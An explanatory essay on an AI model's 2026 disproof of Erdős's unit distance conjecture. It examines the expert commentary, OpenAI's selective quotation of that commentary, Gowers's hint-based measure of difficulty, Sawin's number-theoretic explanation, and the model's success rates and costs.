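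Alon calls the solution "an outstanding achievement" and the construction elegant and clever. In his view, the AI succeeded where many excellent researchers had failed. This comparison slightly overstates the AI's achievement, since most of those researchers were probably trying to prove the conjecture.

He had briefly tried ChatGPT Pro 5.5 and already had the impression that AI could change mathematical research dramatically. The new result convinced him that it is "hard to overestimate the full potential impact of this change". He adds no warning. He mentions his colleagues' explanations of why AI may be better than people at finding such a construction, without endorsing them.

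One brief trial and one theorem were thin evidence for such a broad claim, but later events have supported it. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that on 1 August OpenAI announced ten more mathematical advances by an unreleased model, including solutions to three more Erdős problems. Alon, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, no longer works on them. He told the magazine that he sees no point now that AI can solve them. He has acted on his conclusion, so it is hard to dismiss his comment in May as politeness towards OpenAI.

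### Bloom and the $500 problem

Bloom uses prize money as a rough measure of how much a problem interested Erdős. In 1982 Erdős offered $300 for a proof or disproof of the upper bound n^(1+o(1)), and wrote that the bound would be "very difficult to prove" if true. Bloom suggests that Erdős, who had missed many surprising constructions by then, may have suspected that he was missing another. The first printed offer of $500 that Bloom found dates from 1995 and also covered either outcome. Bloom therefore considers it unambiguous that the AI has solved a $500 Erdős problem. OpenAI asked the model only about the sharper bound, but the model also refuted the weaker one, as the prize required.

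Erdős's prizes ranged from $10 or $25 up to $10,000, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*, so $500 was a serious sum but far below his largest. He was also informal about paying. The mathematician András Hajnal recalled that Erdős paid him only $50 for solving a $250 problem, because Erdős did not like the proof. The amounts roughly reflect what Erdős cared about, but they don't reliably show how hard a problem was.

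Bloom's list of "Top 10 Erdős Problems" is better evidence of the problem's standing, because he published it on 16 April, about three weeks before the model's run. AI systems had recently solved several easy Erdős problems, and some mathematicians had concluded that all Erdős problems were easy. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* quotes Bloom's complaint that these mathematicians saw the problems as "amusing novelties", about as hard as mathematical olympiad questions. The unit distance problem was the only one he chose for the list from discrete geometry. The distinct distances problem was the other strong candidate, but Guth and Katz had almost completely solved it.

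His reservations concern the kind of answer the model found. He writes that a proof of the conjecture would have been "truly incredible". He was slightly less surprised when he learned that the result was a counterexample, and less surprised still when he saw the construction, because in hindsight it is a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalization of Erdős's grid. He asks whether the disproof has taught mathematicians something new about the problem and answers with "a moderated yes".

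Bloom also expects AI's successes to be uneven, and he calls the frontiers of knowledge "very spiky". In Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), published nine days after the announcement, he said that AI had, as far as he knew, done nothing interesting in category theory, a highly abstract field that connects different areas of mathematics.

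### Bloom's dispute with OpenAI in October 2025

Readers had a particular reason to take Bloom's support seriously. Seven months earlier, he had publicly contradicted OpenAI over Erdős problems.

The dispute began with social media posts about GPT-5. Mark Sellke, who later helped check the unit distance proof inside OpenAI, wrote about ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, turned this into a much stronger claim. He wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades.

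On Bloom's website, "open" means only that Bloom knows of no paper that solves the problem. Erdős posed so many problems that a solution in an old journal can go unnoticed for years. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the site changed from open to solved, and Quanta Magazine notes that mathematicians had settled some of these years earlier. GPT-5 had found ten more such cases by searching the literature, which Sellke described accurately and Weil did not.

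Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". Demis Hassabis, head of OpenAI's competitor Google DeepMind, called it embarrassing. Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that the post soon disappeared and that OpenAI staff who had amplified it apologized. Bloom did not object to the model itself. He thought its ability to search the literature was impressive enough without exaggeration.

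So when Bloom called the May 2026 proof valid and surprising, readers could expect that he would have objected if he thought OpenAI was overstating its case. His record is less relevant to whether the proof is correct, which number theorists such as Litt and Sawin are better placed to judge. Ruling out a forgotten solution was also less important than it had been for the earlier problems, because every specialist knew this one was unsolved.

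Bloom benefits from a famous solution, because it draws attention to his website and supports his argument that Erdős's problems are worth studying. That could lead him to exaggerate the problem's importance, but it is unlikely to have led him to admit that the counterexample surprised him less than a proof would have.

Smithsonian magazine describes both events and comments that OpenAI appears to have been more careful the second time. Asking Bloom to examine the claim before publication reduced the risk of another public correction and gave the company an endorsement from its best-known critic on this subject.

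### Wood on failures that nobody reports

Wood had never heard of the unit distance problem before OpenAI's result. She calls the argument "a beautiful application of number theory to a natural, concrete question", but warns against hasty conclusions. She believes the same group of experts would have found a counterexample if someone had asked them to look for one. She also objects that OpenAI's paper does not properly credit closely related work, and warns about how often AI is wrong.

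Wood points out that a successful proof does not show how many times AI has claimed to have a proof and been mistaken. Suppose two companies each announce one correct proof. One company's model produced five supposed proofs before finding a correct one, and the other's produced 500. The announcements could look identical, but a mathematician should be far more suspicious of the next proof from the second model.

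OpenAI's announcement does not give the numbers needed to make this judgement. OpenAI says it tried the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", but not how many there were or how many wrong proofs the model produced. After verifying the proof, it studied how often its models succeed with different amounts of computing power, but only on the unit distance problem. Litt's comment suggests why the missing numbers matter. He observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics so far has come from going through entire lists of problems and solving some of them. Failures are normal with that method, and readers who see only the successes cannot tell how common failures are.

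Other groups have reported more. A Google DeepMind team announced in May that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or about 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. Even this figure doesn't show how often the agent offered false proofs for the other 344.

The First Proof project comes closer to what Wood wants. Johnson (2026), in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, describes how its organizers collected ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, and gave them to four AI systems. Thirty mathematicians then met at Harvard to grade the answers. Some solutions were flawless, some needed minor revisions and others failed. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system gave a correct solution, but a mathematician using only one system might do worse.

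A company that tests its AI models privately can leave failures out of its announcements, but some failures become known because they happen in public. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof on Bloom's website that he and Liam Price had obtained from an AI model. They believed it was the first time a language model had solved an open Erdős problem entirely by itself. Within hours, another user found that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper, and Barreto acknowledged the mistake.

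Wood also warns that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one, and that mathematicians are not prepared enough for this. Experienced readers usually take fluent writing and correct terminology as signs that an author understands the subject, but a language model can produce both without a valid argument. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, told Johnson that it takes considerable effort to convince oneself that an AI proof is right, and complained that AI does not write "in an honest way".

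The problem is worse when nobody with the necessary knowledge reads the proof. By August, Bloom was seeing more and more papers of 100 to 200 pages whose authors had used AI to find the proof, check it and write it up. "No human has read it, and no human is going to read it," he told Quanta Magazine.

None of this casts doubt on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which experts and Lean have both checked. Wood's warning applies to the next AI proof, especially if this success makes readers less careful. She told Scientific American that any mathematician who has not been using the latest models should be surprised. She expects AI to become increasingly important in research, so she wants mathematicians to plan urgently how to keep their work correct, give proper credit and preserve human understanding.

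### Litt, Shankar and Tsimerman

Litt calls the disproof the first result produced autonomously by AI that he finds "exciting in itself". Earlier ones had interested him mainly as signs of what might come later. He leaves a fuller assessment of the mathematics to others, because discrete geometry is far from his own field, algebraic and arithmetic geometry. He had seen AI make only a minimal impact in his field, though he did not expect this to last.

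Shankar agrees with Bloom on the mathematics but differs on how large a step it was, and he gives the model more credit for creativity. He writes that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them through to a result. He also considers the proof a very "human" one. He emphasizes that the model turned the usual approach around by fixing the primes and varying the field, while Bloom emphasizes how naturally the construction extends Erdős's grid.

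Tsimerman would accept the paper for any journal, and Gowers would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*. Tsimerman had tried a related construction himself and failed, and he cautions that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished. He suggests that AI may have an advantage because it can explore difficult territory for longer without becoming overwhelmed, but adds that this is "not yet robustly true". Scientific American printed the remark without that qualification.

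### Which comments OpenAI quoted

The main text of OpenAI's announcement quotes short phrases of praise from Gowers and Shankar, and quotes Bloom at greater length, in two passages. A separate panel of quotations opens with one from Alon.

| Author | What the announcement quotes | What its main text leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Alon | The problem's fame, and the "outstanding achievement" | No reservations to leave out |
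| Gowers | The result is a milestone in AI mathematics | His relief that the model had not proved the conjecture |
| Shankar | Models can have original ideas and carry them out | No major reservation to leave out |
| Bloom | The "moderated yes", and his hopes for further discoveries | His dampened surprise, and the possible disappointment of geometers |
| Wood | Nothing | Her praise and all her warnings |

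OpenAI shortened Alon's statement, but the words it cut from the middle only explain that the problem is more than a recreation. It quoted Bloom more selectively. The announcement includes his "moderated yes" and the reasons for the "yes" but omits the next paragraph, so readers learn that he had a reservation without learning what it was. In that paragraph, which begins "On the other hand", Bloom writes that some people in the field may be a little disappointed by how little they learn from the proof.

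Leaving out Wood's warning about false proofs is the more serious omission, because the announcement also lacks the figures needed to answer it. The main text also leaves out Wang's comment, in which he asks whether mathematicians who post their papers online for free also mean to make them available to AI companies, which may profit from the results.

Companies usually quote the most favourable comments in their announcements, and OpenAI linked to the full companion paper. But many people saw only the excerpts that OpenAI or the press had chosen. Physics World, for example, took its Shankar quotation from the announcement. Johnson's article in the Washington Post quotes Alon's phrase "spectacular solution" and Bloom's comparison of mathematics to a cathedral, but omits the reservations in Bloom's comment. The Decoder reported those reservations in detail but did not mention Wood. Scientific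 American, by contrast, included her views on both human researchers and AI.

### Does it matter that OpenAI asked for the comments?

OpenAI was not directly involved in the writing, but it chose whom to approach and could have influenced the result by picking mathematicians who were likely to be impressed. Early access to a remarkable proof may also have made them better disposed towards the company.

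These pressures matter least for the correctness of the proof, which anyone can check. They matter little for the importance of the problem, since Bloom's list and the book by Brass, Moser and Pach came before the result. The comments about AI's future are harder to verify, so readers have more reason to discount them. But the nine did not all say what OpenAI might have wanted. Alon predicted dramatic change, while Wood warned that people could easily misjudge the state of AI from this one success, and Wang declined to comment on where AI is heading.

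The criticism in the companion paper still has gaps, because none of the nine asks OpenAI to reveal what data it trained the model on or how much computing power the proof required. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist at Leiden University who studies computing and mathematics, raised both points in June. In remarks quoted by Smithsonian magazine, Ochigame accused the company of keeping secret the basic information readers need to assess such a result. Ochigame included prompts in that complaint, which is unfair in this case because OpenAI's paper prints the prompt in full.

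Tsimerman, one of the nine, has since joined OpenAI. He announced in July, on the day he received the Fields Medal, that he was leaving the University of Toronto for the company. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reports that he regards AI safety as the most important issue of our time. Quanta Magazine does not report when he and OpenAI began to discuss the job. If they had begun by May, he should have disclosed the discussions alongside his comment.

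## What did Gowers mean by recommending the Annals?

In the paper by Alon and colleagues, Tim Gowers calls the model's result a milestone in AI mathematics. He explains in the same sentence that he "would have recommended acceptance without any hesitation" if the *Annals of Mathematics* had received such a paper from a human author and wanted "a quick opinion" from him.

### A quick opinion and a referee's report

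Princeton University and the Institute for Advanced Study publish the *Annals*, which many mathematicians regard as the most prestigious journal in mathematics. It prints only a few dozen papers a year. Such journals usually judge a paper in two stages. An editor first asks one or more experts for a quick opinion on whether the result, if correct, is important enough to publish. If the opinions are favourable, a referee checks the proof closely, which can take months or years.

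Gowers's remark belongs to the first stage. He opens his comment by saying that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to make a detailed assessment, and he wrote it after seeing the reactions of people who had that background. His remark is therefore good evidence of how much the result matters to a leading combinatorialist, but it adds little evidence that the proof is correct.

Jacob Tsimerman's verdict is similar, but he doesn't ask the reader to imagine a human author. He would accept the paper "for any journal without hesitation". As a number theorist who had tried to build a counterexample himself, he could judge the difficulty of the construction as well as the fame of the problem.

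Gowers adds that no earlier AI-generated proof had come close to this standard. A recent comparison is the work he described in his blog post *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, 2026), published on 8 May, twelve days before the announcement. The model took about an hour to produce work he rated as PhD-level, and he contributed no serious mathematics himself.

Will Sawin thought the advance over earlier cases was smaller than Gowers did. In an interview for Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model ‘Disproved’ a Famous Math Conjecture*, he said the reasoning was not much cleverer than in the most impressive earlier cases he had seen. He did find the idea more technically intricate, and the problem was bigger and better known. The two views are compatible if Gowers was judging importance, since settling a famous problem counts in a paper's favor at a journal even when the argument is only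 somewhat more ingenious than earlier ones.

Scientific American wrote that the proof would likely appear in the top journal "if humans had done it alone". This kept Gowers's condition about a human author but changed his recommendation into a likely publication, although a favourable quick opinion only gets a paper to the next stage. The Decoder quoted his remark with its condition. A writer for the Mathematical Association of America similarly remarked that a graduate student who had found the counterexample would now be a celebrity.

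### Has the Annals published results like this?

The closest precedent is Guth and Katz's theorem on distinct distances, which appeared in the *Annals* in 2015. It nearly settled the other question from Erdős's 1946 paper, so the journal's editors clearly consider problems of this type important enough to publish work on. But Guth and Katz proved what Erdős had expected, and they introduced methods that other mathematicians later used widely. We therefore can't infer from their paper how the editors would treat a counterexample built mainly from known tools.

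Giles Gardam's 2021 paper is a better guide to that. Gardam disproved Kaplansky's unit conjecture, which was about 80 years old. It concerns group rings, whose elements are finite sums of group elements with coefficients from a field. The conjecture is that if only the identity of a group has finite order, then the only elements of the group ring with a multiplicative inverse are single group elements times nonzero constants. Gardam found an element with 21 terms, and coefficients modulo 2, whose inverse also has 21 terms. To check the example, one computes the 441 products of terms and confirms that 440 cancel in pairs, leaving the identity.

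The *Annals* published Gardam's counterexample in a paper of about 13 pages, even though it came from a computer search in a group that specialists already knew well. So a short counterexample to an old conjecture can be enough for the journal. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture requires considerably more theory than Gardam's example, and the problem is at least as well known.

In his comment, Daniel Litt suggests that the unit distance solution has the same flavour as Zeev Dvir's proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture. Both were well-known problems solved by a short, clever argument. Huang's seven-page paper appeared in the *Annals* and Dvir's in the *Journal of the American Mathematical Society*, another leading journal.

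These precedents make Gowers's judgement plausible, but they are all successes. Journals don't publish lists of rejected papers, so outsiders can't tell how many short solutions to old problems the *Annals* has turned down.

### Has any journal published the proof?

No journal appears to have published the model's proof, the companion paper or Sawin's paper with the exponent 1.014. The reference page *Erdős unit distance exponent* cites OpenAI's result as a blog post. The copy of the companion paper on Noga Alon's website lists no journal. Gizmodo calls Sawin's paper a preprint, meaning a paper released before peer review. These sources date from the first few months after the announcement and cannot rule out a submission, because journals normally keep submissions confidential.

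The lack of a published version is weak evidence about quality. Guth and Katz released their proof in November 2010 and waited more than four years for publication, while Gardam waited about nine months.

OpenAI could not submit its paper to the *Annals* as it stands, because the paper lists only the company as its author. According to the Annals of Mathematics' *Submission Guidelines*, authors must be human and take full responsibility. If an AI contributed an idea or a proof, the authors must describe the contribution and state where it appears in the paper. According to the London Mathematical Society's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), its own journals have a similar ban because an AI tool cannot be accountable for the work.

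Neither rule excludes a proof that an AI found. Mathematicians who had checked the model's argument could submit it under their own names and declare where it came from. Gowers probably specified a human author only to set aside the novelty of an AI author and have the mathematics judged by the usual standard, but the journal's current rules do require a human author.

### Why Gowers was relieved

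While Gowers still thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture, he wondered whether it would soon be "all over for mathematicians". He was very relieved to learn that it was a disproof.

Gowers could more easily imagine a model that lacked some essential mathematical ability finding a counterexample than a proof. A proof seemed to need a major new idea, since the conjecture had resisted even the tools that Guth and Katz introduced. A computer might find a counterexample by trying many things until one happened to work. He stresses that he is not claiming this happened.

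Sawin told Gizmodo that disproving the upper bound is easier "in some sense" than proving it, because a proof has to cover every possible set of points in the plane, while a disproof lets one choose the sets. The person choosing still has to find the right sets among infinitely many and prove that they work.

### Measuring difficulty in hints

Gowers makes the comparison more precise with "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts", an idea discussed in his research group on automatic theorem proving at Cambridge. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By analogy, the complexity of a proof modulo experts is the length, in bits, of the shortest hint that would let an expert reconstruct it.

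The length alone is a poor measure, because an expert can do without a hint of k bits by trying all 2^k possible strings of that length. Gowers therefore suggests something like

2^k + t,

where t is the time the expert needs to reconstruct the proof once the hint is known. A longer hint reduces t but increases 2^k. The table uses invented numbers, with time measured in units of one trial string.

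| Hint | Strings of that length, 2^k | Time to finish, t | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10,000 | 10,001 |
| 5 bits | 32 | 500 | 532 |
| 12 bits | 4,096 | 100 | 4,196 |

The best hint here has 5 bits. The 12-bit hint saves the expert more work, but it would be much harder to find by chance. The number of possible strings doubles with each added bit, so a machine that can test a thousand times as many strings gains only about ten bits (2^10 is 1,024).

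The formula counts one unit for each string, as if an expert could see immediately that a hint leads nowhere. If ruling out each wrong hint took as long as completing the right one, the 32 strings in the second row would take 32 × 500 = 16,000 units, more than working without any hint. Gowers acknowledges that the formula leaves out the time spent exploring possible hints, and thinks one can adjust for it.

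### Three hints for the unit distance problem

Gowers imagines a book that translates strings of bits into hints, with the shortest strings for the most commonly useful hints. His first hint for the unit distance problem is to look for a counterexample. That hint might take a single bit, with 0 for "look for a counterexample" and 1 for "look for a proof".

Gowers argues that this bit should count for more than one, because hardly anyone expected the answer. He gives no figure, but in information theory an event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. If an expert gave the conjecture a 5% chance of being false, the first hint would be worth about 4.3 bits, and at 1% about 6.6.

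The second hint, to take the best construction known and generalize it, would also have a short code because it is useful for so many problems. Erdős's grid consists of Gaussian integers, so an algebraist would naturally try other rings of integers. Gowers thinks this leads quite quickly, with no further help, to replacing Q(i) with L(i) for a totally real field L, as the model did.

Gowers then had to ask Sawin what an expert would still be missing. Sawin proposed the third hint, which is to let the degree of the fields grow while using only prime ideals of bounded size. This goes against the more natural plan of fixing one field and letting the primes grow. That plan only recovers Erdős's bound and, as Sawin explains in his comment, gives no sign that changing the field would help.

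Gowers thinks the third hint could be compressed, even though it sounds much more specific than the other two, because an expert at this stage is already working with number fields. Its first half might become a general suggestion to try a non-uniform version of the problem, which here would mean choosing a different field for each size of point set instead of one field for all sizes.

Sawin doubted that even this would reduce the rest of the proof to an exercise. The expert would still have to find towers of fields in which the chosen primes split and the class number stays under control. Gowers expects these steps to add little to the total, because most of the necessary ideas were already in the literature. An expert who knew the relevant papers would need no hint, and anyone else might only need to be told to look them up.

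### Would Guth and Katz's proof need a longer list?

Gowers guesses that an expert would have needed considerably more hints to find Guth and Katz's proof, because it combined several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to distances. Their argument begins with two pairs of points, p and q, and r and s, that are the same distance apart. Exactly one combination of a rotation and a translation moves p to r and q to s. Apart from pure translations, the motions that take p to r can be represented as a straight line in three-dimensional space. A motion that also takes q to s lies where that line meets the line for q and s. Counting equal distances among n points thus becomes counting intersections among about n² lines. Guth and Katz bounded that count by cutting space into pieces with the zero set of a polynomial, and by using results on surfaces made up of lines.

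If the guess is right, the model found a proof that needed only a short list of hints, which would justify his relief. But he admits to "speculating wildly" and calls the comparison a hunch. No one has written out either list in full, and he assigns no lengths to the hints he gives.

Gowers's treatment of published ideas also weakens the contrast. György Elekes and Micha Sharir had already worked out the translation into lines in space before Guth and Katz wrote their proof, and Dvir had shown the power of polynomials in a related problem. By the rule he applies to the unit distance problem, an expert could have looked up both ideas. That leaves mainly the new way of dividing space with a polynomial and the realization that these pieces belonged together.

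Hindsight also affects both lists. Sawin proposed the third hint after reading the model's proof and finding a shorter proof, and a hint usually looks more natural to someone who knows where it leads. The length of a list also depends on the expert. A specialist in class field towers might need only the third hint, but a discrete geometer might need much more help after it. A fairer test would give hints to experts who had not seen a solution and record how far each one got, but it is too late to do that for these two problems.

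### What Gowers wrote in August

Gowers returned to these ideas on 12 August, after OpenAI had announced ten more results. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), he observes that almost all the most famous problems AI had solved by then were settled by examples or counterexamples. He adds that language models can also prove difficult theorems.

Gowers no longer thinks it is enough to distinguish proofs from counterexamples, because the logical form of a statement does not determine whether establishing it counts as a proof or a counterexample. Ivan Vinogradov proved that there is a number N such that for every odd n above N there are three primes that sum to n. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture has the same form. It says that there is a δ such that for every N there is a set of at least N points with the required number of pairs at unit distance. Yet everyone would call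 the first a theorem and the second a counterexample. The difference is that Vinogradov had to deal with every large odd n, whereas the model could choose which points to use.

Gowers suspects that AI's real advantage is in problems where it helps to try many fairly standard ideas, which happens to suit some searches for counterexamples. He says experts are often amazed at first, then decide that a suitable specialist could have found the argument with "the right small hint". People may keep an advantage where the search is too large for brute force and a solver has to sense early which paths are worth following. In terms of the formula, that sense reduces the effort a wrong hint wastes. He had not yet seen much of it in his own conversations with ChatGPT, but thought models might well acquire it within a year or two.

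He also says that a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem would convince him that they had. The problem is to find how many points one can choose in a space with coordinates modulo 3 without having three on a line. The 2016 proof gave a far better bound than earlier ones, by a method completely different from anything Gowers had thought of trying. By contrast, the unit distance disproof generalizes the first construction anyone had tried.

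The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* complains that The Decoder reduced this post to the view that language models are strong calculators but poor creative thinkers. Gowers had called the new results "extraordinarily impressive" and expected rapid improvement. He warned that the post might soon be of interest mainly as a record of what AI could do in early August 2026.

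## Would mathematicians have found the counterexample without the model?

Mathematicians would probably not have found the counterexample soon, because hardly anyone was looking for one. The signed comments in the paper by Alon and colleagues differ on how hard one would have been to find. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks a suitable group of experts would have found one quickly if they had looked. But Jacob Tsimerman had tried and failed, and Will Sawin explains why the most natural approach gives no sign that it could ever work.

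### Wood's imagined group

Wood believes that if someone had assembled a group with the same level and type of expertise a month earlier and asked it for a counterexample, it would have found one in about the time the mathematicians spent reading and thinking about the model's proof. This is a bold claim, because they spent less than two weeks and the problem had been open for 80 years.

She adds that without the model's proof, nobody would have had a particular reason to look for a counterexample or to bring these experts together, and the experts might not have agreed to take part. On this view, the model's main contribution was to try something that people could have done but had no particular reason to attempt.

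Her imagined experiment also gives the experts a good deal of help. Asking them for a counterexample already provides the first of Gowers's hints, and filling the room with number theorists would have been a further hint about where to look.

Bloom explains the 80-year delay by listing four conditions that a good mathematician had to meet, which were unlikely to occur together. Wood's experiment would satisfy three of them.

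| Bloom's condition | How close the nine had come | Would Wood's experiment supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Spend significant time on the problem | Alon knew it well, but Shankar and Wood had never heard of it | Yes, by request |
| Seriously try to disprove the conjecture | Tsimerman had tried briefly, Gowers never | Yes, by request |
| Believe that other number fields are worth exploring at length | Tsimerman had tried fields of bounded degree | Not necessarily |
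| Know enough class field theory to see that existing theorems provide the fields | Litt knew the towers but little about the problem | Yes, by the choice of experts |

Bloom did not meet the fourth condition himself, although he knew the problem's history as well as anyone. His blog post of 31 May, *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields* (Bloom, 2026), was aimed mainly at "the me-of-a-month-ago", who knew little algebraic number theory. Wood's claim is more plausible because it concerns a group, in which no single member has to meet every condition. The claim depends mostly on whether her group would have believed for long enough that other number fields could help.

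### Tsimerman's attempt

Tsimerman had come closest to finding the counterexample. Boris Alexeev, who later announced the complete Lean proof, suggested the problem to him, and he tried to build a counterexample from a family of number fields of bounded degree but made no progress. He also considered letting the degree grow, but he calls this "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. It takes a lot of time, and it is hard to keep any guiding intuition while deciding how large everything should be.

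Tsimerman's attempt is the closest thing to a real trial of Wood's experiment, and it can support either answer. He came within one step of the right idea without help from AI, but had good reasons to stop there. He received the Fields Medal two months after the announcement, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain why he stopped. But he worked on the problem only briefly, and Wood's group would have included Sawin, who simplified the model's proof after reading it.

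### Why a fixed field gives no encouragement

In his comment, Sawin explains why someone who tried other number fields might reasonably have given up. Erdős's grid consists of Gaussian integers up to a large size. The natural generalization is to fix another CM field K = L(i), where L is totally real of degree f, and take all integers of K up to a large size in every embedding. Sawin shows that this gives the same bound for every choice of K.

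For simplicity, we can leave the points unscaled and count pairs whose difference w satisfies w·c(w) = α, where c(w) is the complex conjugate of w and α is a chosen integer of L. Dividing by √α turns these pairs into unit distances. Suppose that α is a product of s different prime ideals of L, each of which splits into a conjugate pair in K. Choosing one ideal from each pair gives 2^s ideals. The class group reduces the number of usable choices, but only by a constant factor for a fixed field, so each point has about 2^s partners.

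The number of points needed grows with the norms of the prime ideals. The norm of a prime ideal is the number of different remainders that division by it can leave. If N is the product of the s norms, the differences w have absolute value about N^(1/(2f)) in each embedding, and the points have to fill a window of about that radius. The window has 2f real dimensions, so the number of points n is proportional to N.

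To get the most partners for a given n, use the prime ideals with the smallest norms, say all the suitable ones with norm below X. By the prime number theorem for ideals, every number field has about X/log X prime ideals of norm below X. About half of those in L split in K. This gives

s ≈ X/(2 log X) and log n ≈ X/2.

(Sawin's comment prints X in place of X/2 in the second formula, a slip that does not affect the argument.) Since log X is then close to log log n, the number of partners is about

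2^s ≈ n^(log 2 / log log n).

This is Erdős's bound, with the same constant log 2, and the degree f has dropped out.

A small example shows why a larger field gains nothing. There are 25 ordinary primes below 100. In Q(√2), 11 of them split into two prime ideals each, giving 22. The prime 2 contributes one ideal of norm 2, while 3 and 5 do not factor and have norms 9 and 25. Q(√2) therefore also has 25 prime ideals of norm below 100. The exact match is a coincidence, but the ratio of the two counts tends to 1 as the bound grows. In fields of higher degree, a completely split prime yields more ideals, but fewer primes split completely.

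Comparing the smaller terms of the formula for fields of degree 2, 4 and 6 would also give no reason to try degree 1,000. Sawin points out that the largest of these terms have size about √X and come from the zeros of the field's zeta function, a relative of the Riemann zeta function. They outweigh any effect of the class number, and they oscillate, so a given field does better than average for some X and worse for others.

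The calculation holds the field fixed while X goes to infinity, whereas the model held X fixed and let the field grow. In the nine mathematicians' tower, the prime 101 splits completely in every field, so a field L of degree 1,024 has 1,024 prime ideals of norm 101. The estimate X/log X is only about 22 at X = 101, but it becomes accurate only when X is very large compared with the field's discriminant. The whole gain comes from small primes in large fields, where the estimate is not yet accurate.

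Few people would have continued without what Scientific American calls an "enticing hint of success". But the square-root construction Terence Tao describes on his blog, What's new, is an easier intermediate step. Tao can easily imagine a different history in which people or AI found this construction first and added the towers later. That makes an unaided human discovery more believable, although the construction came from work with Anthropic's model Mythos after OpenAI's announcement.

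### How experts did once they knew where to look

Two of the nine soon tested part of Wood's claim on another problem. For a finite set A of numbers, let A+A be the set of all sums of two elements and AA the set of all products. For A = {1, 2, 3, 4}, there are 7 different sums and 9 different products. The sum-product conjecture, which Erdős published in 1976, is that at least one of the two sets must have nearly |A|² elements when A is large.

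By 31 May, eleven days after the announcement, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) had disproved the sum-product conjecture for sets of real numbers in *The Sum-Product Conjecture Is False for Real Numbers*. Their sets come from totally real fields of growing degree. They used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board early on, and it suggested one short lemma, but they describe the main ideas as almost entirely human.

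Experts of the kind Wood had in mind built a counterexample to a famous conjecture in days, but they did so after the model's proof had inspired them to reconsider number fields of large degree. Their proof also needed far less number theory than the model's. Their result supports the part of Wood's claim about ability but leaves open whether her group would have considered such fields for the unit distance problem unprompted.

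The same explanation for the delay seems to apply to both problems. According to a June post on Computational Complexity (2026), the ideas needed for the sum-product result already existed, but the right combination was hard to find and algebraic number theory was not a standard tool in the area.

### What the model tried first

The model also met discouraging signs, according to the rewritten chain of thought that OpenAI released. It first tried simple constructions, but separate copies of a good set only diluted the count, and sums of general unit vectors, roots of unity and powers of (3+4i)/5 all fell short of Erdős's grid. For an upper bound, it considered Guth and Katz's bound on equal distances, but this gives only about n^(3/2)·√(log n), which is weaker than the known n^(4/3).

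Its first attempt with number fields was no more promising. With a fixed degree, powers of a single number gave too few directions. The model considered letting the degree grow with n, but the point set would then grow too. Tsimerman stopped near this point. Even after the model decided that number fields deserved "a closer look", it suspected that the disadvantages of a larger field might cancel the benefit of the extra choices. It continued partly because it had no quick theorem showing that the Gaussian integers were optimal.

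Arul Shankar notes in his comment that the model spent most of its chain of thought looking for a counterexample. He says it moved quickly through ideas from many areas until a paragraph that begins "Suppose optimistically that", then worked out the proof methodically. Shankar sees an ingenious original idea in this. Bloom emphasizes patience more, and writes that AI gets its most surprising results by "persevering down paths" that a person might dismiss.

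The document is consistent with both a long search and a good idea, since the two do not exclude each other. It is better evidence about which ideas the model tried than about how much effort each one took, because OpenAI had the text rewritten and shortened. It also shows the model trying to prove the upper bound, so the model was not simply following a recipe for building counterexamples.

### How often models succeed

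According to Understanding AI, OpenAI's chart of its later tests shows that the internal model solved the problem in about half of its runs at the largest computing budget, so at that budget the original success was not a rare accident. If the runs are independent, four of them would have about a 94% chance of producing at least one proof.

The test is weaker evidence about what the model could do on other problems. OpenAI chose this problem because the model had already solved it, so we can learn little from its success rate here about the problems where it failed.

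Rybin (2026), in *On LLM Math Capabilities*, compares OpenAI's curve with the simpler strategy of running a model several times and keeping the best answer. If one run succeeds 10% of the time, at least one of two independent runs will succeed 19% of the time. In his comparison, longer reasoning raised the success rate more than using the same extra computing power for separate attempts would have. This fits Bloom's view that persistence mattered.

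Rybin also estimates what the successful run cost. The published summary has about 120 pages. If the full chain of thought was 20 times as long, which is a guess, it had 2,400 pages, or at most one to two million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. At $50 per million tokens, the highest price Rybin knew of for running a model directly, that would cost at most $100. At the public price of GPT-5.5 Pro, $270 per million tokens, the same text would cost up to $540.

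Even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would help explain why the model found the counterexample first. Wood's group would have needed nine busy specialists to set aside their own work for an attempt that most of them would have expected to fail. A company can try a list of problems without expecting any particular attempt to succeed. Gowers similarly comments that AI has less need to ration its time, so it can try quite hard to prove statements that seem unlikely to be true.

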